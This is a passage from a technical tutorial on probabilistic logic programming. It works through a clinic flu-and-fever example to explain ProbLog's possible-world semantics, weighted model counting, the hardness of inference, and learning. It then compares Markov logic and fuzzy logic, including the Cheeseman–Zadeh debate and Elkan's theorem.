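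| Flu | Flu causes fever | Infection | Infection causes fever | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.00315 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 0.00135 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.05985 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 0.02565 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.00035 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.02835 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.00315 |

The last column adds up to 0.12185, so that is the probability of a fever.

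Adding the probabilities of the two explanations gives too high a probability of fever. Flu explains a fever with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the other infection explains it with probability 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, which add up to 0.125. The world in the top row contains both explanations, so this sum counts its 0.00315 twice. In Poole's 1993 system or PRISM, the staff would have had to rewrite the rules so that the infection explains a fever only when flu does not. The explanations would then have probabilities 0.09 and 0.91 × 0.035 = 0.03185, which add up to the correct 0.12185.

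### What happens to Ben

To account for an observation, we discard the worlds that contradict it and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If the patient has a fever, only the seven worlds in the table remain, and their probabilities add up to 0.12185. The patient has flu in the first five, whose probabilities add up to 0.09035, so the probability of flu is now 0.09035 / 0.12185, or about 0.74.

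Suppose a test then shows that the patient has the other infection. Five of the seven worlds remain, with a total probability of 0.03635. The three with flu account for 0.00485 of that, so the probability of flu falls to about 0.13. It stays slightly above the original 0.1 because a fever is a little more likely in a patient who has both illnesses. In Heckerman's network, news of an earthquake made a burglary less likely in the same way.

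Ben, who has flu and no fever, left the classical knowledge base with no possible worlds. In the ProbLog program, three worlds contain flu without a fever. Their total probability is 0.00965, so the program predicts almost one such patient in every hundred. Once the staff record Ben's case, only those three worlds remain, and the staff can still draw sensible conclusions from them. For example, the probability that he also has the other infection falls from 5% to 1.6%, because that infection would probably have given him a fever.

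This addresses two parts of the complaint about brittleness. An exception has a weight instead of being impossible, and new information can lower a belief that earlier information raised. But the rules are still as strict as in any logic program. In every world where a patient has flu and flu would give them a fever, they have a fever. The program can handle Ben's case only because a basic fact, rather than the rule, represents the possible exceptions.

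### A choice for every patient

With variables, the staff can cover all their patients at once:

```
0.1::flu(X) ← patient(X).
0.9::flu_causes_fever(X) ← patient(X).
fever(X) ← flu(X), flu_causes_fever(X).
```

*Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck et al., 2013) treats each line like the first two as shorthand for a separate basic fact about each patient. For a clinic with 3,000 patients, the two lines stand for 6,000 independent choices.

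The first version of ProbLog attached probabilities to whole rules and made one choice for each rule instead of one for each patient, as *A Top Down Interpreter for LPAD and CP-logic* (Riguzzi, 2007) explains. If the staff gave "flu causes fever" a probability of 0.9 in that version, the rule would hold for everyone in 90% of the possible worlds and for nobody in the other 10%. Ben's case would then prove that the rule did not hold, and Ann's flu would no longer be any reason to expect a fever. Nilsson's logic had the same problem with "everyone with flu has a fever". Making a separate choice for each patient avoids it, because Ben's exception leaves Ann's probability at 0.9.

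Rules with variables can also describe how flu spreads within a household. The staff replace the line that gives every patient a 0.1 chance of flu with these:

```
0.1::caught_outside(X) ← patient(X).
0.3::infects(Y,X) ← lives_with(Y,X).
flu(X) ← caught_outside(X).
flu(X) ← flu(Y), infects(Y,X).
```

In a household of just Ann and Ben, Ann has flu if she caught it outside (probability 0.1) or if Ben caught it outside and infected her (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). The probability that at least one of these happened is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.127.

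The last rule creates a loop, since Ann's flu can depend on Ben's and Ben's on Ann's. Bayesian networks, PRISM and Poole's later Independent Choice Logic do not allow loops. The loop causes no problem in ProbLog because a logic program derives its conclusions starting from the facts. If neither patient caught flu outside, the program cannot derive that either has it, so neither does. Classical logic would also permit a world in which each has flu only because the other infected them.

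### From worlds to a circuit

Listing every world soon becomes impossible. A program with 40 basic facts has about 1.1 trillion worlds. Fierens and colleagues avoid the list by turning the program into a formula of propositional logic with weights:

1. Replace the variables with particular individuals, and keep only the rules that bear on the question or the evidence. If the staff ask about Ann, they can drop patients with no connection to her.
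2. Turn the rules into a formula. For the single patient, it reads: fever ↔ (flu ∧ flu_causes_fever) ∨ (infection ∧ infection_causes_fever). The "only if" half comes from the closed-world assumption, because the program mentions no other way to get a fever. Rules with loops need a more elaborate translation.
3. Add the evidence to the formula, and give each basic fact its weights. "Flu" has weight 0.1 and "not flu" has weight 0.9. "Fever" and "not fever" both have weight 1, since the basic facts already determine which of them holds.

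The weight of a world is the product of the weights of the facts and negated facts in it. Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all the worlds that satisfy a formula. A conditional probability is the count for the statement in question and the evidence together, divided by the count for the evidence alone, as *Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming* (2025) describes. The 0.74 for flu given a fever was 0.09035 divided by 0.12185.

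Solvers first compile the formula into a circuit so that they don't have to visit the worlds one at a time. Early versions of ProbLog used binary decision diagrams, which are like flow charts of yes-or-no questions. The clinic's formula needs four questions. The last column gives the probability that the patient has a fever, starting from each question.

| Question | If yes | If no | Probability of a fever |
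|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flu? | go to 2 | go to 3 | 0.1 × 0.9035 + 0.9 × 0.035 = 0.12185 |
| 2. Would flu cause a fever? | fever | go to 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.035 = 0.9035 |
| 3. Other infection? | go to 4 | no fever | 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 |
| 4. Would it cause a fever? | fever | no fever | 0.7 |

The solver calculates from the bottom row to the top. It never counts a world twice, because a patient can follow only one path through the questions. Questions 1 and 2 both lead to question 3, so the solver saves work by calculating question 3's value of 0.035 only once. For twenty illnesses of this kind, it would need 40 questions instead of 1.1 trillion worlds.

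ProbLog2, which Fierens and colleagues built, compiles to a more general kind of circuit made of "and" and "or" gates. The solver can add probabilities at each "or" gate because the alternatives exclude one another, and multiply them at each "and" gate because the parts share no variables. Compiling is usually the slow part, but the staff can reuse the circuit. If flu becomes twice as common in January, they change 0.1 to 0.2 and rerun the calculation, which gives a fever a probability of about 0.21. *XLOG* (2026) presents a system that runs this process on graphics processors and proves that each circuit is equivalent to the formula it came from.

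### Why counting is harder than finding

Some formulas have no small circuit, and there are good reasons to think that no method will always be fast. Finding one world that satisfies a formula is in a class of problems called NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is slow. Counting all the satisfying worlds is in a class called #P ("sharp P"). Counting is at least as hard as finding, because anyone who knows the number of solutions also knows whether there are any.

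Given a list of explanations for a fever, finding a world where the patient has one can be much easier than computing its probability. A solver can find such a world by making the facts in any one explanation true, but to compute the probability it has to consider all the explanations and their overlaps. De Raedt, Kimmig and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Inductive Querying Using ProbLog* (2010) that computing the probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P, even though the basic facts are independent.

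The textbook way to correct for overlaps is to add the probabilities of the explanations, subtract those of all the pairs, add back those of all the triples, and so on. Ten explanations require 1,023 terms and twenty require 1,048,575. According to De Raedt, Kimmig and colleagues, an earlier system that used this method could handle about ten explanations, while decision diagrams can handle tens of thousands. Even tens of thousands may be too few, because a network with a few dozen links can easily have a million paths between two points.

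Finding the single most probable explanation is much easier, because it doesn't require accounting for overlaps between explanations. For the clinic's fever, that explanation is flu, with probability 0.09. A doctor who only wants to know what to test for first may not need the fever's total probability, 0.12185.

The 2007 solver could also stop early and return a lower and an upper limit. Suppose it has completed the explanation from flu but has only reached "infection" in the other. The lower limit counts only the completed explanation, which gives 0.09. The upper limit assumes that the unfinished explanation will succeed whenever there is an infection, which gives 1 − 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.1355. Searching further brings the limits closer together.

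### Searching for links between genes

De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen tested the 2007 solver on link discovery, the task of measuring how strongly two items in a large network are connected. The items were genes, proteins and other biological concepts. Each link had a probability, and two rules defined a path as either a single link or a link followed by a path. The solver had to find the probability that some path joined two given items.

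Riguzzi later used the same data and described it in more detail. The full network surrounded four genes associated with Alzheimer's disease and had 5,220 items and 11,530 links. The researchers drew samples of 200, 400 and so on up to 5,000 links, each containing the one before, and repeated the sampling ten times. ProbLog could answer the question on samples with up to 4,600 links, or about 40% of the network. Riguzzi's own program, for a language with a richer kind of rule, could handle only smaller samples.

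Riguzzi also tried to convert the problem into a Bayesian network, but the conversion ran out of memory. On a small problem about throwing dice, however, the Bayesian software handled longer games better than Riguzzi's program. In these tests, logic programming had the advantage on problems with many individuals, where most of the possible connections are irrelevant to the question.

By 2010, De Raedt, Kimmig and colleagues were applying ProbLog's methods to a biological network with about a million items and seven million links, using approximations such as considering only the most probable explanations. These figures show how large a network the solver could handle, not whether the links it rated as probable were real.

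### Recent methods

Some newer solvers start calculating without first collecting all the explanations. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that fixes the basic facts one at a time and checks after each step whether the answer is already certain. If it is, the solver can handle a whole group of worlds at once. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) presented an earlier version.

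In the clinic's program, suppose the solver sets "flu" and "flu causes fever" to true. The patient then has a fever whatever the other two facts are, which settles four worlds with a total probability of 0.09. If the solver instead sets "flu" and "infection" to false, there is no fever, which settles four more worlds with a total probability of 0.855. The probability of a fever must then lie between 0.09 and 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. If the solver stops there and reports the midpoint, 0.1175, its error can be at most 0.0275 and is actually about 0.004. If it continues until it has settled every world, the answer is exact.

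Valentin and colleagues compared the exact method with ProbLog on adding long numbers when each digit is uncertain, as when a computer reads poor handwriting. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of digits. Their method solved problems with seven or more digits in each number, where ProbLog ran out of time. They generated the digit probabilities at random, so the comparison measured only the speed of the reasoning. The method is fast when a few facts determine the answer in many worlds, but in the worst case it still has to examine every world.

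### Learning the probabilities from records

McCarthy and Hayes objected that people do not usually have the probabilities. The clinic's staff could find them by counting if the records listed every basic fact for every patient. But no record shows whether flu *would* cause a fever in a patient who does not have flu, and many records do not show whether the patient has flu.

Fierens and colleagues handle such gaps with expectation maximisation, a standard method. It starts by guessing the probabilities, then uses the program to work out how likely each unrecorded fact is for each patient. It treats those likelihoods as fractional counts, calculates new probabilities from them, and repeats these steps until the probabilities barely change.

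Suppose the staff's records contain only whether each of 100 patients had a fever, and 30 did. The staff trust their other figures and want to learn only the probability of flu. Under the initial guess of 0.1, each patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.74, and each patient without one has it with probability 0.011. The expected number of flu cases is 30 × 0.74 + 70 × 0.011, or about 23, so the new estimate is 0.23. Repeating the step brings the estimate to about 0.31, at which point the program predicts a fever in 30% of patients, matching the records.

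The records would fit just as well if flu had stayed at 0.1 and the other infection had a probability of 0.33. However many patients the clinic has, it can't tell which illness caused the fevers by counting them. The method will still return a number, but that number may depend only on the initial guess. The staff need at least some test results to tell the two illnesses apart.

De Raedt, Kimmig and colleagues describe another approach, which starts from questions paired with the probabilities their answers should have. It adjusts the numbers in the program step by step to reduce the error. In both approaches, someone has to write the rules or another program has to find them.

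### Markov logic

A rival approach keeps the sentences of first-order logic and attaches a weight to each one. Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos set it out in 2006 under the name Markov logic. A world that breaks a sentence is less probable than it would otherwise be, but not impossible. The probability of a world is

exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z,

where w₁ is the weight of the first sentence, n₁ is the number of individuals (or pairs, or larger groups) for which that sentence is true in the world, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Belle gives the example of a weight of 1.2 on the sentence that friends of smokers smoke. Each pair of friends who break it makes a world about 3.3 times less probable.

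This is a very direct answer to brittleness. The clinic can keep its original rule, "everyone with flu has a fever", and give it a weight of 2.2. Each exception then makes a world nine times less probable. As the weight grows, exceptions approach impossibility and the rule behaves as it does in classical logic. For a single patient, the four worlds are:

| Possible world | Relative weight | Probability |
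|---|---|---|
| Flu and fever | 9 | 0.32 |
| Flu, no fever | 1 | 0.04 |
| Fever, no flu | 9 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 9 | 0.32 |

Under this rule, a patient with flu has a fever with probability 9/10, as intended. But the rule also implies that a patient about whom the staff know nothing has flu with probability 10/28, or 0.36, and a fever with probability 0.64, although nobody supplied either number. The staff can correct this by giving weights to "flu" and "fever" as well, but a weight generally can't be interpreted without the others. In ProbLog, the 0.1 before "flu" is the probability of flu.

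Russell points out a more serious problem: weights that suit one number of individuals may not suit another, and adding irrelevant individuals can change a prediction by any amount. Suppose the only sentence is "if there is an outbreak, then x has flu", again with a weight of 2.2. With one patient, the probability of an outbreak is 0.36. With ten patients, none of them examined, it falls to about 0.003, because each new patient adds another case in which the rule could fail if there is an outbreak. In a ProbLog program that lists an outbreak as a basic fact with probability 0.1, the probability stays at 0.1 when more patients are added.

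Markov logic has its own advantages. Its sentences can take any form, with "or" and "not" anywhere, and can even contradict one another. The staff can write that people who live together usually have the same illness without deciding who infected whom, whereas ProbLog needs a direction for every rule and a probability for every basic fact.

Fierens and colleagues explain, however, that Markov logic cannot in general define a relation in terms of itself, as the two path rules do. Suppose the clinic wants to trace contacts from Ann to Carla. First-order logic can require that if Ann is linked to Ben and Ben to Carla, then Ann is linked to Carla. It cannot generally exclude worlds where Ann and Carla are linked with no chain of contacts between them. But any ProbLog program can be rewritten in Markov logic once its variables have been replaced with particular patients.

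### Are the basic facts independent?

Two patients can easily catch flu in the same outbreak, so a program that makes flu an independent basic fact for each of them gives the wrong probability that both have it. If each has a 0.1 chance of flu, the program gives 0.01.

The staff can fix this by adding the common cause to the program. Suppose an outbreak has probability 0.2, and a patient has flu with probability 0.42 during an outbreak and 0.02 otherwise. Each patient's probability of flu is still 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.1. But the probability that both have flu is now 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02², or about 0.036, and learning that Ben has flu raises Ann's probability from 0.1 to about 0.36. The dependence between Ann and Ben comes from the rules, because all the basic facts in the new program are independent.

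Independent facts can produce outcomes that exclude one another. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, ticket 1 wins with probability 1/1,000. If it loses, ticket 2 wins with probability 1/999, and so on until the last ticket, which wins for certain if all the others lose. Every ticket then has the same chance of winning, exactly one wins in every world, and "ticket 7 loses" has a probability of 0.999. The program represents without contradiction both facts that caused trouble for classical and default logic.

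Independence is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, because any Bayesian network of yes-or-no variables can be written as a ProbLog program. The difficulty is that someone has to notice the dependence and describe it. If the staff know only that two facts tend to occur together, they must invent a hidden cause to express this. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025) addresses this problem for Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog, by allowing the basic facts to be correlated.

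### Causes that nobody listed

The closed-world assumption brings back a form of brittleness. The clinic's program lists two causes of fever, so none of the 16 worlds contains a patient who has a fever but neither illness. If a patient with heatstroke arrives with a high temperature and negative tests for both illnesses, the evidence has probability 0. The program then cannot answer any question about that patient, because every conditional probability would be 0 divided by 0. Giving no answer is no more useful than deriving that Ann has a broken leg, as the classical knowledge base did.

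The usual remedy is to add a basic fact for all the causes that nobody listed:

```
0.01::unlisted_cause.
fever ← unlisted_cause.
```

The model can now account for the patient with heatstroke. The added line also lowers the probability of flu given a fever from 0.74 to 0.69, because the earlier figure was correct only if the list was complete. The value 0.01 is mostly a guess, but leaving the line out would be equivalent to setting it to 0.

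The assumption also applies to individuals. Languages like ProbLog normally treat the names in the program as a complete list of distinct individuals. If the clinic has one file for "A. Smith" and another for "Anna Smith", the program treats them as two patients. Russell favours languages that can express uncertainty about which individuals exist and which names refer to the same one. One of these, BLOG, lets users state probabilities for the number of objects of each kind.

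### Where one distribution is too much or too little

A valid ProbLog program always defines exactly one probability distribution, so its probabilities never conflict. This is hard to ensure when people state separate constraints on probabilities. However, the staff cannot leave a number out. If they know only that the probability of flu is between 0.1 and 0.4, they have to choose a value or run the program at both ends of the range, which gives a probability of fever of 0.12 in one case and 0.38 in the other. This works for a single unknown number but quickly becomes laborious when there are many.

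The probabilistic logics of Halpern and Bacchus leave such questions open because their sentences can express constraints. Belle gives a formula in which one event is more probable than another and the less probable one has a probability of at most 0.6. Many distributions satisfy this formula, and the logic does not select one.

*Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) offers a compromise by adding facts whose weight can be assigned to a group of possibilities. Suppose a laboratory reports that exactly one of two swabs, Ann's and Ben's, was positive, but has lost the labels. The full weight is assigned to "Ann or Ben" and none of it to either patient alone. The extended program gives every statement a belief, which counts only the evidence that guarantees the statement, and a plausibility, which counts all the evidence compatible with it. For "Ann's swab was positive",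 the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1. Solvers such as ProbLog's can be adapted to compute both.

Loops that pass through "not" cause the opposite problem, because they can leave a program without a unique distribution. The rules for the two rooms in the earlier plan form such a loop. The distribution semantics needs exactly one outcome for each choice of the basic facts, but these rules allow two and don't determine how to divide the probability between them. Fierens and colleagues therefore exclude such programs from ProbLog. Programs can still use "not" without a loop, as in the rule that flu causes a fever unless the patient has taken paracetamol. The staff could replace the loop with a basic fact that puts Ann in room 1 with probability 0.5, but they would then be assigning a probability to something the receptionist is free to decide.

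## Is a degree of truth the same as a probability?

Two patients at the clinic can both be rated 0.5 for "feverish" for different reasons. A perfect thermometer reads exactly 38.0 °C for Dan, so "Dan is feverish" is true to degree 0.5 on the straight-line membership function. Nobody has taken Eva's temperature yet. About half of the patients who arrive looking as she does turn out to be above 38.0 °C, so the staff give her a 0.5 probability of having a fever.

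An accurate reading will change Eva's probability to 0 or 1, but measuring Dan again will change nothing, because the staff already know his temperature. A nurse with time for one measurement should therefore go to Eva. Of 100 patients like Eva, about 50 have a fever, so a clinic that treats every fever needs about 50 doses. If the clinic instead has 100 patients like Dan, they are all in the same condition, so the staff have no reason to treat only some of them and need either 100 doses or none.

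*From Fuzzy to Annotated Semantic Web Languages* explains the difference in terms of possible worlds. In a theory of uncertainty, every sentence is either true or false in each world, and the numbers express how likely each world is to be the actual one. In a fuzzy theory, a sentence can have an intermediate value within a single world. Someone who knew everything would give the statement about Eva a probability of 0 or 1, but could still call Dan feverish to degree 0.5.

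### Why probabilities have no truth tables

Fuzzy logic calculates the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B. The probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of "A and B", but they do limit it. Elkan, Berenji and colleagues (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, a printed debate between a critic of fuzzy logic and its defenders, give the limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

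If A and B each have probability 0.5, "A and B" can have any probability from 0 to 0.5. Let A be "Eva has a fever". The table shows three choices of B, each with probability 0.5.

| B | P(A and B) | t-norm with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Eva has a fever | 0.5 | minimum |
| A fair coin lands heads | 0.25 | multiplication |
| Eva does not have a fever | 0 | Łukasiewicz |

The minimum is always the upper limit on the probability of "A and B", the Łukasiewicz function is always the lower limit, and multiplication is correct when A and B are independent. Using one of these functions for all probabilities assumes that every pair of sentences is related in the same way. No new function would solve this, because it would have to give three different answers for 0.5 and 0.5, depending on how A and B are related.

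Dubois, Godo and Prade (2014), in *Weighted Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, report that no measure of uncertainty can be truth-functional for all the connectives without becoming trivial. Probability is truth-functional only for "not", since P(not A) is always 1 − P(A). Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013, first published 1995), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, see truth-functionality as the main difference between fuzzy logic and probability. They add that degrees of truth allow truth tables but do not require them.

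Charles Elkan, the critic in the 1994 debate, gave an example of using fuzzy operations on evidence. Suppose the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. If a watermelon is a melon that is red inside and green outside, taking the minimum gives "this is a watermelon" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thought the answer should be higher, because the two features support each other. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets replied that probability could not give a higher answer either, since "A and B" is never more probable than A.

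Both sides have a point. A probabilistic system would account for the support earlier. In a shop where most green melons are red inside, seeing a green rind would raise the probability of red flesh above 0.5, and so raise the probability of a watermelon. The minimum cannot do this because it uses only the two strengths, not the relationship between rind and flesh.

### Two rules for one conclusion

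Fuzzy logic programming attaches degrees of truth to the facts and rules of a logic program. Suppose the staff write two rules and apply them to a patient who certainly has both illnesses:

```
0.6: feverish(X) ← flu(X).
0.6: feverish(X) ← infection(X).
```

A typical fuzzy system starts by giving every conclusion degree 0. For each rule, it combines the degree of the rule with the degree of its condition, using a t-norm, and raises the conclusion's degree to the result if the result is higher. It repeats this until no degree changes. Both conditions here have degree 1, so each rule gives 0.6. The system takes the larger of the two results, which is also 0.6.

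In a probabilistic program, the same numbers mean that each illness independently causes a fever with probability 0.6. The patient has no fever only if neither illness causes one, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the probability of a fever is 0.84.

Each answer is correct for its own reading of 0.6. In the clinic's membership function, degree 0.6 corresponds to 38.2 °C, so under the fuzzy rules either illness guarantees a temperature of at least 38.2 °C. Having both illnesses does not guarantee 38.5 °C. If 0.6 is a probability, a second illness adds a second chance of a fever, so it should raise the total probability of one.

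A fuzzy program can also produce 0.84. The formula x + y − xy, which MYCIN used to combine certainty factors, is one of the standard fuzzy versions of "or", and 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84. To see the remaining difference, suppose that both illnesses cause a fever only in patients with a certain immune response, which 60% of patients have:

```
0.6::responds.
fever ← flu, responds.
fever ← infection, responds.
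```

A patient with both illnesses now has a fever exactly when the response is present, so the probability is 0.6. ProbLog gives this answer because it adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the patient has a fever. A program that computes 0.6 for each rule and then applies x + y − xy still gives 0.84, because it treats the two rules as independent when both depend on the same fact.

In return, the fuzzy program has less to calculate, because it stores one number for each sentence and never has to correct for overlapping explanations, the task that makes exact probabilities so slow to compute. The programmer must still choose a t-norm. If a third rule, that feverish patients need rest, holds to degree 0.9, then a patient who is feverish to degree 0.6 needs rest to degree 0.6 under the minimum, 0.54 under multiplication and 0.5 under the Łukasiewicz function.

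Degrees of truth are useful for ranking. Straccia gives a rule for finding cheap sports cars that scores each car by multiplying the degree to which it is cheap by the degree to which it is a sports car. A car is cheap to degree 1 if it costs 10,000 or less, and the degree falls linearly to 0 at 15,000. A car that costs 12,000 is therefore cheap to degree 0.6, and if it is a sports car to degree 0.8, its score is 0.48. The buyer knows the car's price and design, so the score does not measure uncertainty, as a probability would.

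### Cheeseman against Zadeh

Peter Cheeseman and Lotfi Zadeh debated this question in consecutive papers at the 1985 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, Cheeseman (1985) argued that probability, understood as a measure of belief, can solve the problems that fuzzy theorists thought it couldn't. He found that the fuzzy approaches had "exactly the same representation" as the probabilistic ones, with similar rules of calculation. Where the rules differed, the probabilistic approach assumed less information. For example, the fuzzy rule for "and" takes the minimum of two values and so always gives one number, while probability theory gives a range until the missing information is supplied.

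Zadeh (1985), in *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, argued that probability theory is not expressive enough. His example was "it is very likely that Mary is young", where "young" is a vague word and "likely" is a vague description of a probability. He asked how a probabilist would represent this sentence, and how anyone could infer from it the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

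We can interpret the sentence using Straccia's expected truth, which is the average of a sentence's degree of truth over all possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that "young" has degree 1 up to age 25 and falls linearly to 0 at 45, and that we have three guesses about Mary's age.

| Age | Probability | Degree of "young" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 29 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
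| 35 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The expected truth of "Mary is young" is 0.8. If "likely" has degree 0 at a probability of 0.5 and rises linearly to degree 1 at 0.9, then a probability of 0.8 counts as likely to degree 0.75. A common fuzzy treatment of "very" squares the degree, so "it is very likely that Mary is young" is true to degree 0.75², or about 0.56.

We can answer Zadeh's other question from the same table. Squaring the degrees of "young" gives the degrees of "very young", whose average is 0.67, so "Mary is not very young" has an expected truth of 0.33. But Zadeh wanted to infer the answer from the sentence alone. Even if we know the expected truth of "young" is exactly 0.8, the answer can lie anywhere between 0.20 and 0.36. It is 0.36 if Mary is certainly 29, and 0.20 if there is an 80% chance that she is under 25 and a 20% chance that she is over 45. In the debate that Elkan and colleagues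 published nine years later, Zadeh conceded that inferences with vague probabilities can produce results too unspecific to be informative, and can require a lot of computation.

Apart from the choice of membership functions, this calculation uses only ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, which supports Cheeseman. But the probabilities of Mary's possible ages do not determine what "young" means, and Zadeh was right that someone has to supply that meaning. A probabilist can try to do so with more probabilities. In the 1994 debate, Elkan suggested that the degree to which 1.80 m is tall might be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall if they knew only the person's height. Dan's 0.5 would then be the probability that a nurse would call him feverish.

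Expected truth can also be the same for Dan and Eva even though their cases differ. If Eva's temperature is equally likely to be 37.0 or 39.0 °C, the expected truth of "Eva is feverish" is 0.5, the same as for Dan. If a system stores only the expected truth, a nurse cannot use it to decide whose temperature to take.

### Can a contradiction be half true?

If "Dan is feverish" is half true, Zadeh's operations make "Dan is feverish and Dan is not feverish" half true as well. The simplest form of Fine's argument about the pink and red blob applies here. The contradiction should be plainly false and "Dan is feverish and Dan is feverish" should be half true, but a truth table has to give both sentences the same value because their parts have the same values.

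The first and last rows of the table about Eva ruled out truth tables for probabilities in the same way. The conclusion is hard to dispute for Eva, because she cannot both have a fever and not have one, but for Dan it depends on what a borderline case is. People do say of someone like him, "Well, he is and he isn't." Dubois, Prade and Smets found intermediate values natural for borderline cases such as a man 1.75 m tall, who may be neither completely tall nor completely not tall.

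A fuzzy logician who agrees with Fine can switch to Łukasiewicz or Gödel logic, where the contradiction is completely false. The logician must then accept an odd "and" in Łukasiewicz logic or an odd "not" in Gödel logic.

Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel offered a more dramatic case in the debate that Elkan and colleagues published. John Doe's plane has crashed in a remote place, and nobody knows whether anyone survived. If we give "John Doe is alive" a degree of truth of 0.5, fuzzy logic makes it half true that he is both dead and alive. DeSilva and Attikiouzel concluded that a machine must use probability theory to reason as people do. But the 0.5 should have been a probability, because we are uncertain whether John Doe is alive and "alive" is not vague here. The example shows the harm in confusing a degree of truth with a probability, and it does not affect Fine's objection about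 Dan.

Interpreting degrees as votes makes Fine's objection harder to avoid. Suppose each of 100 nurses sets a threshold for "feverish", and 50 of them count 38.0 °C as feverish while 60 count 38.2 °C. The 50 who accept the lower temperature also accept the higher one, so the share who accept both is 0.5, which is the minimum of the two shares. But if Dan's temperature is 38.0 °C, the minimum also gives 0.5 for "Dan is feverish and Dan is not feverish", which no nurse accepts.

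The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voting normally produces probabilities, which are not truth-functional. It adds that voting can recover the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x if each voter has a fixed level of scepticism and judges compound sentences in line with it. Even then, a contradiction can have degree 0.5 only if half the voters accept it. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to side with Fine.

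### Elkan's theorem

In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, the original version of the article in the 1994 debate, Elkan (1993) made the broader claim that an apparently reasonable version of fuzzy logic has only two truth values. That logic uses Zadeh's 1965 operations and requires sentences that are equivalent in classical logic to have the same degree of truth.

The proof compares two ways of expressing "if A, then B":

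- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

Let A be "Ann is shivering", with degree 0.3, and let B be "Ann is feverish", with degree 0.4. The first sentence means that Ann is not shivering without being feverish, and its degree is 1 − min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.7. The second means that she is either feverish or neither shivering nor feverish, and its degree is max(0.4, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6. The sentences are equivalent in classical logic, so their degrees should be the same. Because they differ, the assumed values of 0.3 and 0.4 are impossible.

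The degrees disagree whenever A is less true than B and the degrees of A and B add up to less than 1. If we plot the degree of A against the degree of B on a square, these cases fill one of the four triangles formed by the diagonals. Exchanging A and B, or replacing them with their negations, rules out the other three triangles. Only the diagonals remain, so B must have either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree. The sentence "a patient at 41 °C is feverish" has degree 1, so every other sentence, compared with this one, must have degree 0 or 1.

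In the replies that Elkan and colleagues published, George Klir and Bo Yuan objected that a single equivalence excludes only one triangle. Elkan answered that he meant the equivalence to hold for all sentences, including negated ones, in which case the proof works. The more important dispute was whether fuzzy logic should accept the equivalence at all.

Zadeh's reply identified the step that fuzzy logic rejects. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and not B)" has the same degree as "not A, or B", which is 0.7 in the example. To get from there to Elkan's other sentence, one must add "and (B or not B)". This changes nothing in classical logic, where "B or not B" is always true, but here it has degree 0.6 and lowers the result to 0.6. The theorem therefore implicitly assumes the law of excluded middle, which fuzzy logic had rejected from the beginning. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that no author in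 the field had seriously considered requiring such equivalences. Hájek and colleagues attribute some well-known misunderstandings of fuzzy logic to neglecting the difference between classical and many-valued equivalence.

Elkan replied that the danger was practical, because someone simplifying a set of rules might swap one of these sentences for the other without noticing that the swap depends on excluded middle. He also argued that dropping excluded middle is not enough to prevent the collapse. Intuitionistic logic, which allows "A or B" to be asserted only with a proof of A or a proof of B, rejects excluded middle but accepts its double negation, "not not (A or not A)". When "not" is 1 − x, two negations cancel, so for Dan that sentence has degree 0.5. A fuzzy logic with these operations must therefore give up some laws that even intuitionistic logic keeps.

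The theorem doesn't refute fuzzy logic, because nobody has to accept its premise. It does show that engineers can't simplify fuzzy rules with the familiar laws, since one exchange in the example produces an error of 0.1. Some reasoning remains safe, and Dubois, Prade and Smets cite a result by R. C. T. Lee about resolution, a standard method of automated proof that derives a new sentence from two others. If both original sentences have degrees above 0.5, the degree of the new one lies between theirs.

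### The missing expert systems

Elkan also searched for applications of fuzzy logic. It was a commercial success in controllers, which turn sensor readings into settings for machines such as cameras and gearboxes. But in abstracts from two databases, covering more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988, Elkan found no report of an expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. At a 1993 conference on applied AI, three of the 16 systems in use involved fuzzy logic, but all three used it only to assign degrees of membership to their inputs and drew conclusions by other methods.

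Elkan argued that fuzzy controllers succeed because they avoid the conditions in which fuzzy logic fails. Most had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20, and no rule used another rule's conclusion. Engineers also adjusted the numbers until the machine worked well, which could compensate for a poor choice of operations. An expert system for diagnosis needs longer chains of reasoning. Hamid Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA, replied that some newer controllers, including one for a helicopter, did have several levels.

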